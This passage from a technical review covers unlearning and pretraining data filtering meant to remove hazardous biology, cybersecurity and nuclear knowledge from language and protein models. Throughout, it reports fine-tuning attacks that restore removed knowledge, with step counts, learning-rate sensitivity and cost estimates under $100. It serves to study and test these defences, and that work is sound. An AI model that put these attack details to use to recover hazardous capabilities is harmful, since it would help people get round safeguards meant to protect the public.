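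Weight Distortion was compared with Catastrophic Forgetting, an older method that just keeps training on the retain set while shrinking the weights. The attack used only images from the retain set.

| Method | Passes over the data | Forgotten pictures, before → after attack | New pictures, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% → 66.1% | 92.8% |
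| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% → 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% → 58.6% | 89.6% |

A single pass of Weight Distortion provides most of its resistance and lowers accuracy on new pictures by about three points. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the most resistant methods were also the least accurate. The full 100 passes took about 2.5 hours, nearly as long as retraining the classifier, so only the single-pass version saves much time. TAR took nine hours and added no resistance in these experiments.

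Weight Dist Reg, the method that pushes directly for distance, was also less dependable than the main results suggest. It became vulnerable to relearning when Siddiqui and colleagues reused its settings on ResNet-34, a network with about twice as many weights. They suspected that the reused settings were the cause. Confusingly, the appendix that reports this result also lists Weight Dist Reg among the methods that resisted relearning well.

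Moving the weights a long distance can't guarantee resistance to relearning. In the two-weight network, changing a = 1,000 and b = 1 to a = −1,000 and b = −1 moves the weights a distance of 2,000 and leaves every output the same. Large networks have many such symmetries, since swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the outputs. A method optimized for distance could therefore move the weights far without removing any knowledge. In the methods tested, greater distance went along with greater resistance, so a small distance is a useful warning sign.

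Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Earlier work found that this can bring back knowledge in an unlearned language model without any training. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't see this in their classifiers. They suggest that unlearning changes each weight in a large language model so little that rounding can return it to its old value.

Siddiqui and colleagues' attack worked somewhat better when they fine-tuned on pictures from the retain set than on new pictures of the same kind. This limitation also matters for secrets, because an outsider attacking a weapons laboratory's model would have the public part of its training data but probably not the laboratory's own unclassified files. However, Siddiqui and colleagues ran most of their attacks at one low learning rate, and other settings might make the attack stronger. TAR had also looked strong until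 somebody varied the training settings.

Nobody appears to have shown that the approach works on a large language model. The difficulty is repairing the model after adding random noise. A classifier recovers after one pass over 49,500 images, but a language model's retain set is most of its training data.

### Training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) discard the old weights entirely. They first unlearn the material by any ordinary method, then train a new network (the student), which never held the material, to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned model (the teacher). Developers normally use this technique, called distillation, to make small copies of large models that take less compute to run.

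They arrived at this through an experiment in which they trained a model that knew the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen any of it. This is about as good as an unlearning target can get, yet a little fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back. So training a model to behave exactly like a clean one can leave its hidden abilities in place, and a better forget loss may not solve the problem.

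When they gave the same kind of training to a student with random starting weights, the student picked up the behaviour and left the hidden ability behind. In general form, its training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

which is the gap between the two models' predictions for the next token, averaged over ordinary text.

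The two-weight network shows why. A teacher with a = 1,000 and b = 0 outputs zero for every input. A student that starts with both weights at 0.1 and learns to output zero is not pushed toward a weight of 1,000, because the teacher's outputs don't reveal that it has one.

There is a more general argument, which uses the definition of removal from Deeb and Roger. Let Y be a removed fact. If the student starts from random weights and its training text says nothing about Y, then everything it could know about Y came through the teacher's outputs, and

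$$I(\text{student's weights}; Y) \le I(\text{teacher's outputs on the training text}; Y)$$

This inequality holds for every attack on the student, whereas the resistance of every other method in the field depends on which attacks people thought to try. However, the right-hand side may not be zero. The teacher gives probabilities for its whole vocabulary at every token, and small traces of a secret could survive in numbers that look harmless. Nobody knows how to measure those traces for a real model. A teacher whose unlearning failed would also pass on any hazardous knowledge still in its outputs.

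Starting from random weights means paying for most of the original training again. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, in which the student is a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha \beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the teacher to destroy. At α = 0 the student is identical to the teacher, so nothing has improved, and at α = 1 it is a random network. Intermediate values need less repair than α = 1 but leave more of the unwanted knowledge in place. The inequality above does not apply to them, because the student's weights are partly copied from the teacher's.

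At its strongest setting, UNDO made small models as resistant to relearning as models retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The method required labeling only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted. These figures come from synthetic language and arithmetic tasks. UNDO also improved resistance on WMDP, but Lee and colleagues did not show that it matched full retraining there.

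A saving of 20% to 40% is modest, but the reduced need for labelling may matter more. Sorting trillions of words into safe and dangerous is a large job, and mistakes leave hazardous text in the new model's training data. A weapons laboratory has already marked its classified documents, so it benefits less from avoiding this work than a company trying to remove dangerous biology from a web crawl.

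Distillation seems a poor choice for a model built like Chandler, the laboratories' shared prototype. A distilled student would have to learn much of what the public Llama weights already contain, whereas starting again from those weights takes little computation. However, distillation could preserve physics skill that the model gained from classified work, because the student could learn it from the teacher's answers to unclassified questions. The inequality only limits what passes to the student, so it doesn't settle whether the skill itself would reveal something classified.

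### Changing the directions that facts don't share

Xiao and colleagues (May 2026) went back to editing the original model, but more selectively. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), avoids the dominant directions in the model's activations. Many facts share these directions, and relearning works fastest there.

Before unlearning starts, MCU records the model's activations on the forget set and finds the average activation and the directions of greatest variation. It then strips these from any list of activations h:

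$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle \, v_k$$

Here v₀ is the direction of the average, v₁ onwards are the directions of greatest variation, and the angle brackets denote how much of h lies along each direction. K was 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology. The subtraction leaves the part that differs from passage to passage.

MCU isn't a complete method, since it needs an unlearning loss to work on. The best results came with MLP Breaking, which acts on the blocks of a language model that seem to store much of its factual knowledge. For hazardous text, it trains each block's output to be at right angles to what the block produced originally. With MCU, the loss for one token becomes

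$$\max\left(0, \; \frac{\langle P(h), P(h_0) \rangle}{\|P(h_0)\|^2}\right)$$

where h₀ is the original output. The loss reaches zero once the new output has nothing in common with the old one in the directions that are left.

The best versions also include an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang published in September 2025. CIR filters the weight changes themselves. For one layer, an ordinary training step changes the weights by a product of two lists of numbers: the activations a coming in, and the gradient g at the output. CIR removes the most common directions from both before multiplying:

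$$\Delta W = -\eta \, (P_g \, g)(P_a \, a)^{\top}$$

Xiao and colleagues' explanation for why this helps is that relearning reverses a change at a speed roughly proportional to the variance of the activations along one direction times the variance of the gradients along the other. If CIR confines the changes to directions where each variance is a tenth as large, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many steps.

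They tested these combinations on Llama 3.1 8B with the split-facts test. The scores below are for the held-out facts, before and after the attack.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
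| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

After a rough correction for guessing, the attack on the last version recovered about a fifth of the original cybersecurity knowledge, a seventh of the dates and almost none of the biology. Against RMU, the same attack had recovered about nine tenths of the cybersecurity knowledge and the dates.

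The model also lost less general ability than TAR's models did. Its MMLU score fell from 65.1% to no lower than 63.8%, and its loss on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by at most 1%. The Wikipedia result is more reassuring, because TAR's models had also kept a passable multiple-choice score while losing the ability to solve school mathematics problems.

CIR seems to account for most of the improvement. Adding MCU to plain MLP Breaking lowered the score after the attack by 3.8 points on cybersecurity and 1.3 on biology, while adding CIR lowered it by 18.6 and 29.1. On cybersecurity, SAM did slightly better than MCU as the final addition. The poor verdict on SAM may therefore apply mainly to fragile methods, and SAM may be of some use on a good one.

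The small differences in the table are not very reliable. The held-out fifth had only about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so one question changes the score by two or three points. With MCU, changing K from 2 to 4 lowered the biology score after the attack from 36.7% to 24.3%, a bigger change than most of the gaps between methods. The large drop from plain MLP Breaking to the CIR versions is much harder to explain by chance, and it appeared on all three subjects. Adding MCU to CIR also reduced relearning on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B's cybersecurity score still rose from 29.0% to 36.4%.

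#### Removed, or hidden one fact at a time?

If minor directions only slowed the attacker down, a patient attacker would win. Xiao and colleagues argue that more steps won't help, because the attacker's training text doesn't contain the right signal. Let ρₖ be the share of the variation along direction k that passages on the same topic have in common. For a batch of B passages, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the attacker's gradient along that direction is about

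$$\sqrt{\frac{B \rho_k}{1 - \rho_k}}$$

In a hypothetical example with 32 passages, a direction with ρₖ = 0.9, where the passages all push the weights the same way, has a ratio of about 17. A direction with ρₖ = 0.01, where their effects mostly cancel out, has a ratio of about 0.6.

This plausibly explains why training on some facts wouldn't restore others, but it doesn't show that the others are gone. MCU deliberately changes only what differs between passages, so it may hide each fact separately, a possibility that Deeb and Roger had acknowledged their own test could miss. Held-out facts would then be expected to score low whether they had been erased or hidden separately.

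The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it may not matter at first to an attacker who doesn't already know the hidden facts. It will matter once someone finds a way to recover those facts without knowing them beforehand, because the model's weights will still be in circulation.

Xiao and colleagues tested an attack aimed at their method's weakness, in which the attacker also has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its internal activations on the known facts match the original's. The attack restored the full score after unlearning with gradient ascent, but reached 28.7% on held-out cybersecurity facts and 28.0% on biology after unlearning with CIR and MCU combined.

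Xiao and colleagues describe this as a strictly stronger threat than the usual attack, and the attacker does hold more. But on cybersecurity the special attack did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which had reached 31.6%, so it is weak evidence about the worst case. The theory suggests a more obvious attack that compensates for the slow recovery in the minor directions, but they don't report trying it. They also leave attacks through prompts and recovery through quantization to future work.

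Quantization would be an especially good test of CIR and MCU. Siddiqui and colleagues linked resistance to moving far from the original weights, but these two methods disturb the model so little that its loss on ordinary text hardly changes. Both findings could be right if a small change in the right direction protects as well as a large one in any direction. But if rounding the weights brought the facts back, the edit would have been superficial.

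This approach might also work poorly on weapons secrets. Shankar and colleagues observe that methods that change only selected parts of a model assume the targeted knowledge can be cleanly isolated, which is only approximately true in large models. The forget sets here were a few hundred short sentences, each stating a separate fact. The facts in a weapons document, however, depend on the same physics, and a method that leaves the shared directions alone leaves physics that could be used to work out the rest again.

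### Who has tested what

"None known" in the last column of this table is weak evidence that a method is strong, because these methods are recent and successful attacks may not have been tried or published yet.

| Method | Model size (weights) | Strongest attack tried | Who ran it | Outside adaptive attack published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | 8 billion | Training on 80% of the removed facts | Xiao and colleagues, for a competing method | None known |
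| Weight-space regularization | 11 to 21 million (image classifiers) | Training on the retain set plus 100 forgotten pictures | Siddiqui and colleagues, its makers | None known |
| Distillation after unlearning (UNDO) | Up to about 2 billion | Fine-tuning to restore the removed ability | Lee and colleagues, its makers | None known |
| CIR with MLP Breaking | 8 to 9 billion | Training on 80% of the facts; matching the original model's activations | Xiao and colleagues, for a competing method | Partly: they designed the activation attack to test MCU |
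| MCU with CIR and MLP Breaking | 8 to 9 billion | The same two attacks | Xiao and colleagues, its makers | None known |

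## Models that never saw the material, and what it costs to teach them, 2025–2026

Every method discussed so far starts from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Data filtering leaves that material out of the training data, so a relearning attack should have nothing to recover.

A filtered model, which never saw the material, is the natural benchmark for tamper resistance. If an unlearned model learns the material much faster than a filtered one, some of it was probably still in the unlearned model's weights. But filtered models can also be taught the material, and by October 2026 researchers had estimated that teaching one would cost under $100.

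### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a Llama model had compiled from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need review and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

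The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues revised the WMDP exam before using it to measure the models' hazardous knowledge, because always picking the longest option scores 46% on its biology questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they showed the model no options and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answers. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.

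The main attack fine-tuned the models on the same forget-set papers for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times longer. In a side-by-side test from 2026, covered in the next section, a filtered model lost its protection much faster.

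O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The unchanged scores are better evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge than the 10,000-step result is, because Wikipedia text can revive suppressed knowledge but can hardly teach a model specialist virology.

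Stephen Casper, who co-led the work, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious. They write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training text, and note that the WMDP datasets and exam cost over $200,000 to make. That sum includes questions written by experts, so it overstates the price of the text alone.

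Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but supplying the abstract and also fine-tuning the model defeated every defence the researchers tried. An attacker seeking nuclear secrets would need the secret document to use this method, so it matters less for nuclear secrets than for published biology.

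How well filtering works depends on how well the filter detects hazardous material. Anthropic researchers filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from their models' training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this lowered the score on a test of harmful capabilities only a third of the way to chance.

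### Filtering token by token

A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents will let some stray sentences through, and models can learn from them. GPT-2, which was trained on English documents in 2019, learned some French from occasional quotations.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called token removal, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

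They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text}}$$

In the largest model, token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, meaning the model had learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would after a seven-thousandth of the training. Document filtering slowed it by a factor of about 30. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models learned more medicine while larger filtered models gained little.

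The advantage shrank once the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical papers. Among the 1.8-billion-weight models, the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as the one treated with RMU, which earlier tests had shown to be weak. The model that skipped training on medical tokens needed three times as many as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model only 1.5 times as many. So a large slowdown in the original training is a poor guide to how long a model will resist relearning by someone who has the missing text.

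The poor result for document filtering is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and filter strictness. The blocklist in Deep Ignorance came from the papers used in the attack, and the filter was designed to remove too much rather than too little. A looser filter that lets through a fair amount of medical text leaves the attacker with less to teach the model.

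### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer who filters training data has to train a second model if trusted users need the filtered knowledge. Three related projects tried to produce both models in one training run. They confined the chosen knowledge to a reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete before releasing the rest.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique. Call the reserved weights θ_h and the shared weights θ_s. When the model trains on a hazardous passage, a simplified version of the update is

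$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_h} L, \qquad \theta_s \leftarrow \theta_s - m \, \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_s} L$$

Here L is the loss, η is the learning rate and m is a mask. With m = 1 this is ordinary training, while with m = 0 the passage changes only the reserved weights, so deleting those weights should remove what the model learned from it.

In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to confine the stories about forests and trees. When every forest story was labelled, filtering resisted relearning best, and the new method did no better than RMU once they allowed for the general damage it caused. When they left some forest stories unlabelled, the new method beat filtering. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which the reserved weights become good at predicting forest stories, including the unlabelled ones.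 This leaves little error for the shared weights to correct, so the shared weights learn less about forests.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues made the mask stricter. The original version blocked the training signal at certain activations, but some of it could still reach shared weights. They instead calculated every weight's gradient as usual, then set the gradients of the shared weights to zero. They also switched off the reserved weights on part of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.

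Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. They deleted that head and those units from every layer, then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
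|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered: biology articles removed | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered: medicine, chemistry and environment removed too | 350 | 92 million |
| Biology confined, then deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The whole training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The models in the last three rows needed roughly two thirds of that amount, which is about what one would expect if they were learning the subject nearly from the beginning. The RMU model needed a tenth. This comparison with a model never trained on the material, which Deeb and Roger had asked for, suggests that RMU left most of the biology in place.

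Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model's Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so 0.7% of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked. That is impressive for a language, but it would be less reassuring for a secret that fits into one sentence, because an average over millions of tokens can't show whether that sentence leaked.

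#### A module for nuclear physics

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) chose nuclear physics, virology, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp as the subjects to remove. The nuclear physics text came from arXiv and OSTI, the Department of Energy's public repository of research papers.

Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer. A layer's output is then

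$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where h_in is the layer's input, E_core is the large shared block and E_i is the module for subject i. Setting m_i to 1 switches that module on, and setting it to 0 removes it. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of subjects, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered model.

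Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering, both before and after a relearning attack. Removing the nuclear module from an 800-million-parameter model made a sentence about fission harder to predict, mainly at technical words such as "scission", while the surrounding grammar was no harder to predict.

The attack used only about half a million tokens for each subject, while O'Brien and colleagues had used 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues say that a larger attack would partly restore even a filtered model. They have not tested GRAM with the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and they trained the two largest sizes only once.

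A more basic problem for secrets is that half of the batches of nuclear text in the nuclear experiment also updated the shared weights. Roland and colleagues chose this because the shared part of the model gets better when it learns a little from every subject. In tests on children's stories, they varied how often this happened. An attack brought the model's knowledge of a deleted topic to the level that an ordinary model reaches after 78% of its training when special topics never updated the shared weights, and after 97% when they always did. Even a filtered model scores high on this measure because the stories have so much language in common, but the attack clearly recovered more when special topics updated the shared weights.

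A laboratory would have to block these updates completely, and even that might not be enough. GRAM also switches on a random module during some of the training on ordinary text, so that the shared weights learn to work alongside it. When that module holds secrets, the weights adjust to its output, which is another way for traces of the secrets to reach the shared weights.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a simpler arrangement that avoids both problems. They trained a model on ordinary text only, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each subject. This matched the results of data filtering about as closely as GRAM did, though the adapters worked less well when several were switched on together. Because the original model is frozen, deleting an adapter leaves it exactly as it was. If a laboratory built a weapons model this way on top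 of Llama, the part without secrets would be the public Llama model, so the laboratory would have nothing to unlearn and nothing new to release.

### Protein models and an 80-dollar attack

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) gave a price for undoing the protection, which none of these experiments did. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body.

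A protein language model is trained on chains of amino acids instead of words. During training, it predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Biologists use these models to design and study proteins, and developers usually release the weights. Some developers leave virus data out of the training set to make the model less useful for designing a dangerous virus.

The researchers trained models of the ESM-2 design with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights. They sorted viral proteins into nested tiers. Tier 0, the widest, contains proteins from all viruses and close relatives of those proteins that occur in other organisms. Tier 1 contains only the viral proteins, tier 2 those from viruses that infect organisms with complex cells (such as animals and plants), and tier 3 those from viruses that infect humans. Tier 4 is limited to especially worrying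 pathogens and tier 5 to influenza A. The researchers trained separate filtered models without tier 0, 1, 2 or 3, but at 3 billion weights they filtered out only tier 0 or tier 1. They used the narrower tiers for testing.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins but did almost no harm elsewhere. One test measures how well a model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein correlates with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect correlation. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. For models trained without tier 1, it rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount. The filter mattered more in bigger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine.

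Filtering did most of its damage on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models performed best. For most other families in the mutation test, the researchers couldn't be confident that filtering had made any difference. At 650 million weights, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins but raised the loss by 0.161, only 1.6 times as much.

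They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins and noted when each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The next table shows the computing this took for the models without tier 0, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The prices assume $4 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip running at 34% of its top speed. The paper gives the price for the most expensive case, $47–79, and the others follow from the same rate.

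| Model size (weights) | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 (about 13 cents) | under 0.15 (about 50 cents) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 (about $1–1.50) | under 0.15 (about 50 cents) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 (about $14–15) | 0.6–1.2 (about $2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 (about $16–23) |

The attack did little harm to the model's other abilities. In the model with 650 million weights, it raised the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.026, while closing a gap of around 0.4 on viral proteins.

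Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising compute requirement could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The last step in the table supports this only weakly. The largest model needed three to six times as much total compute as the next one down, but it also uses about four times as much per token, so it may have needed no more training data.

They also found that bigger models needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found that the share shrinks as models grow. The shares aren't directly comparable. Rathi and Radford gave bigger models more training data, so the same number of fine-tuning tokens is a smaller share of a bigger model's data, while the protein models all trained on the same amount.

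#### The price of undoing Deep Ignorance

In a footnote, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100. The four attack runs in that experiment took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. One run that changes all the weights would then take close to ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

A common rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations:

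$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

At the speed assumed for the protein models, that would take about ten hours on one chip. It is more than ten times the computing that Qi and colleagues estimated for one of their attacks on TAR, so filtering raised the price from a few dollars to about fifty.

The estimate depends on one run being enough. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps of training as enough to restore the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood an attack of that length. The difference hardly affects the budget, since an attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500. The estimate also assumes, as stated in the footnote, that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

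### What the low prices measure

In each of these full recoveries, the researchers trained the model on the same kind of material that the filter had removed, and in the protein study they used the removed sequences themselves. The prices are therefore evidence that teaching the material is cheap, but not that the filtered models had kept any of it. Earlier sections drew the same distinction between teaching a fact and recovering it.

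For biology this may make little practical difference. Most viral protein sequences are public, so $79 is a fair estimate of what an attacker would pay, and the filter is a weak safeguard. Nuclear secrets are different, because anyone who could supply the missing documents already has the secrets and would be spending $50 only to get a model that can discuss them.

The threat from a spy who has only part of a weapons file is harder to dismiss. After fine-tuning, the protein models did well on viral proteins absent from the fine-tuning data, because related proteins follow common patterns. Stolen fragments of a weapons file might likewise help a model infer the rest. But the spy could do this just as well with any public model of similar ability, so a filtered model would give them no extra help.

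Only training on text without the missing material can show whether a filtered model retains hidden knowledge of it. The Wikipedia test in Deep Ignorance recovered no such knowledge, but it was a mild attack. Fine-tuning on ten general biology papers had been enough to undo RMU, and the tampering tests in Deep Ignorance did not include fine-tuning on ordinary biology, which would be the closest equivalent to an attack by someone who has only open physics texts.

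One result from the protein study comes closer to such a test. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model, filtered at tier 0, on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before any fine-tuning. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

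The measurements taught the filtered model how mutations affect proteins in general, and viral proteins follow the same chemistry, so its improvement doesn't mean it had already learned about viruses. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Apparently, the filtered model still lacked knowledge specific to viruses.

A report on other filtered biology models is less reassuring. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests for what such models understand about viruses, including how dangerous a virus is. Scale, an AI company that took part, says that harmful knowledge "may persist" in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Similar reasoning may explain this, since a model can build up such knowledge from related organisms that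 the filter left in. For this reason, Tier 0 in the protein study removes the relatives too.

A laboratory can't remove the knowledge related to a nuclear secret in the same way, because that knowledge is ordinary physics and engineering. A model trained without any classified files could still get better at weapons questions after fine-tuning on open textbooks. The useful measurement for an unlearned model is how much more it improves after fine-tuning on the same textbooks than a filtered model of the same size does.

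## Side-by-side tests and the limits of slowing fine-tuning, 2026

For years researchers mostly tested each defence with a different attack. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR for 500 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for about 10,000. The two groups also used different texts and different versions of the exam, so nobody could tell from the published numbers which model was harder to break. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on ten defended models and an undefended one. At the highest learning rate they tried, none of the ten lasted more than about 126 steps on average. They also proved that one broad way of slowing fine-tuning fails against an attacker who is willing to train a larger network.

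### The same attack on ten defences

The attack fine-tunes all of a model's weights on about 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and their answers, then tests the model on the other 255. Each step uses six questions, and training makes at most three passes through the set, or 510 steps. A run stops early if the model answers more than 60% of the held-out questions correctly, or if its perplexity on Wikipedia text doubles, at which point the model is considered broken.

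Rosati and colleagues used five learning rates. No model reached the target within 510 steps at rates below the lowest, and the models broke at rates above the highest. They ran each combination three times, with the questions in a different order each time. They also attacked models that other teams had already released, so errors in reimplementing the defence cannot explain the failures.

The table gives the average number of steps to reach 60% for some of the models, or the final score for any that never reached it.

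| Model | Score before attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 27.5% | not reached (45.6%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Filtered model (Deep Ignorance) | 40.8% | not tried | not tried | not reached (47.6%) | 126 |
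| Untouched Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The filtered model has no results at the two lowest rates because even its unfiltered twin barely learns there.

TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, did best of the unlearned models at the highest learning rate, but it lasted only 66 steps of fine-tuning, which used fewer than 400 exam questions. RepNoise, Domenic Rosati's own earlier defence, failed within about 40 steps at every learning rate except the lowest.

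At the lowest rate, seven of the nine defences applied after training kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps. A developer who tested only at that rate could have reported a success. Qi and colleagues found the opposite problem with TAR, where some attacks failed because they began too abruptly. In both cases the knowledge was recoverable, but the tester had to find the right setting.

Some of the most promising methods are missing from this comparison. Rosati and colleagues left out CIR and Shilov and colleagues' method of confining knowledge to removable weights because neither had public models to test. MCU is also missing because it came out three months later.

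### What a score of 60% measures

The untouched model began at 48.2%, about 12 points below the 60% target. A model that recovered only what it knew before unlearning would still have fallen short, so the step counts include some new learning or exam practice as well as recovery. For this reason, it helps to compare each row with the untouched model's. At the highest rate, RMU took about twice as many steps as the untouched model, and TAR took between six and seven times as many.

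It is unclear what the models learned in those steps. Deeb and Roger used the same kind of split but first removed questions that might help answer one another. The roughly 1,275 questions here are nearly the whole WMDP biology exam, so that filtering can't have happened.

The exam also has the flaw that O'Brien and colleagues found in it, that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A thousand questions with their answers are a good way to learn that trick. Suppose a model knows a share p of the answers and picks the longest option for the rest. If the trick works equally well on the questions it doesn't know, it reaches the target when

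$$p + 0.46\,(1 - p) = 0.60$$

which gives p ≈ 0.26. A model that guessed blindly would have to know about 47% of the answers to get the same score. So part of the climb to 60% could be better guessing, in every row of the table.

With 255 questions on the test, chance can move a score by about six points in either direction, so a run that stops the first time a model passes 60% will sometimes stop on a score raised by chance.

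### Why the filtered model fell in 126 steps

The filtered model's 126 steps, against 10,000 in its makers' own test, used only 756 questions, less than one pass through the training set.

O'Brien and colleagues trained on research papers, so the model had to pick out the facts. The other attack trained on exam questions with their answers, which are much more concentrated and in exactly the format of the test. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped the questions that a model could answer from the options alone, while the 2026 comparison seems to have kept them.

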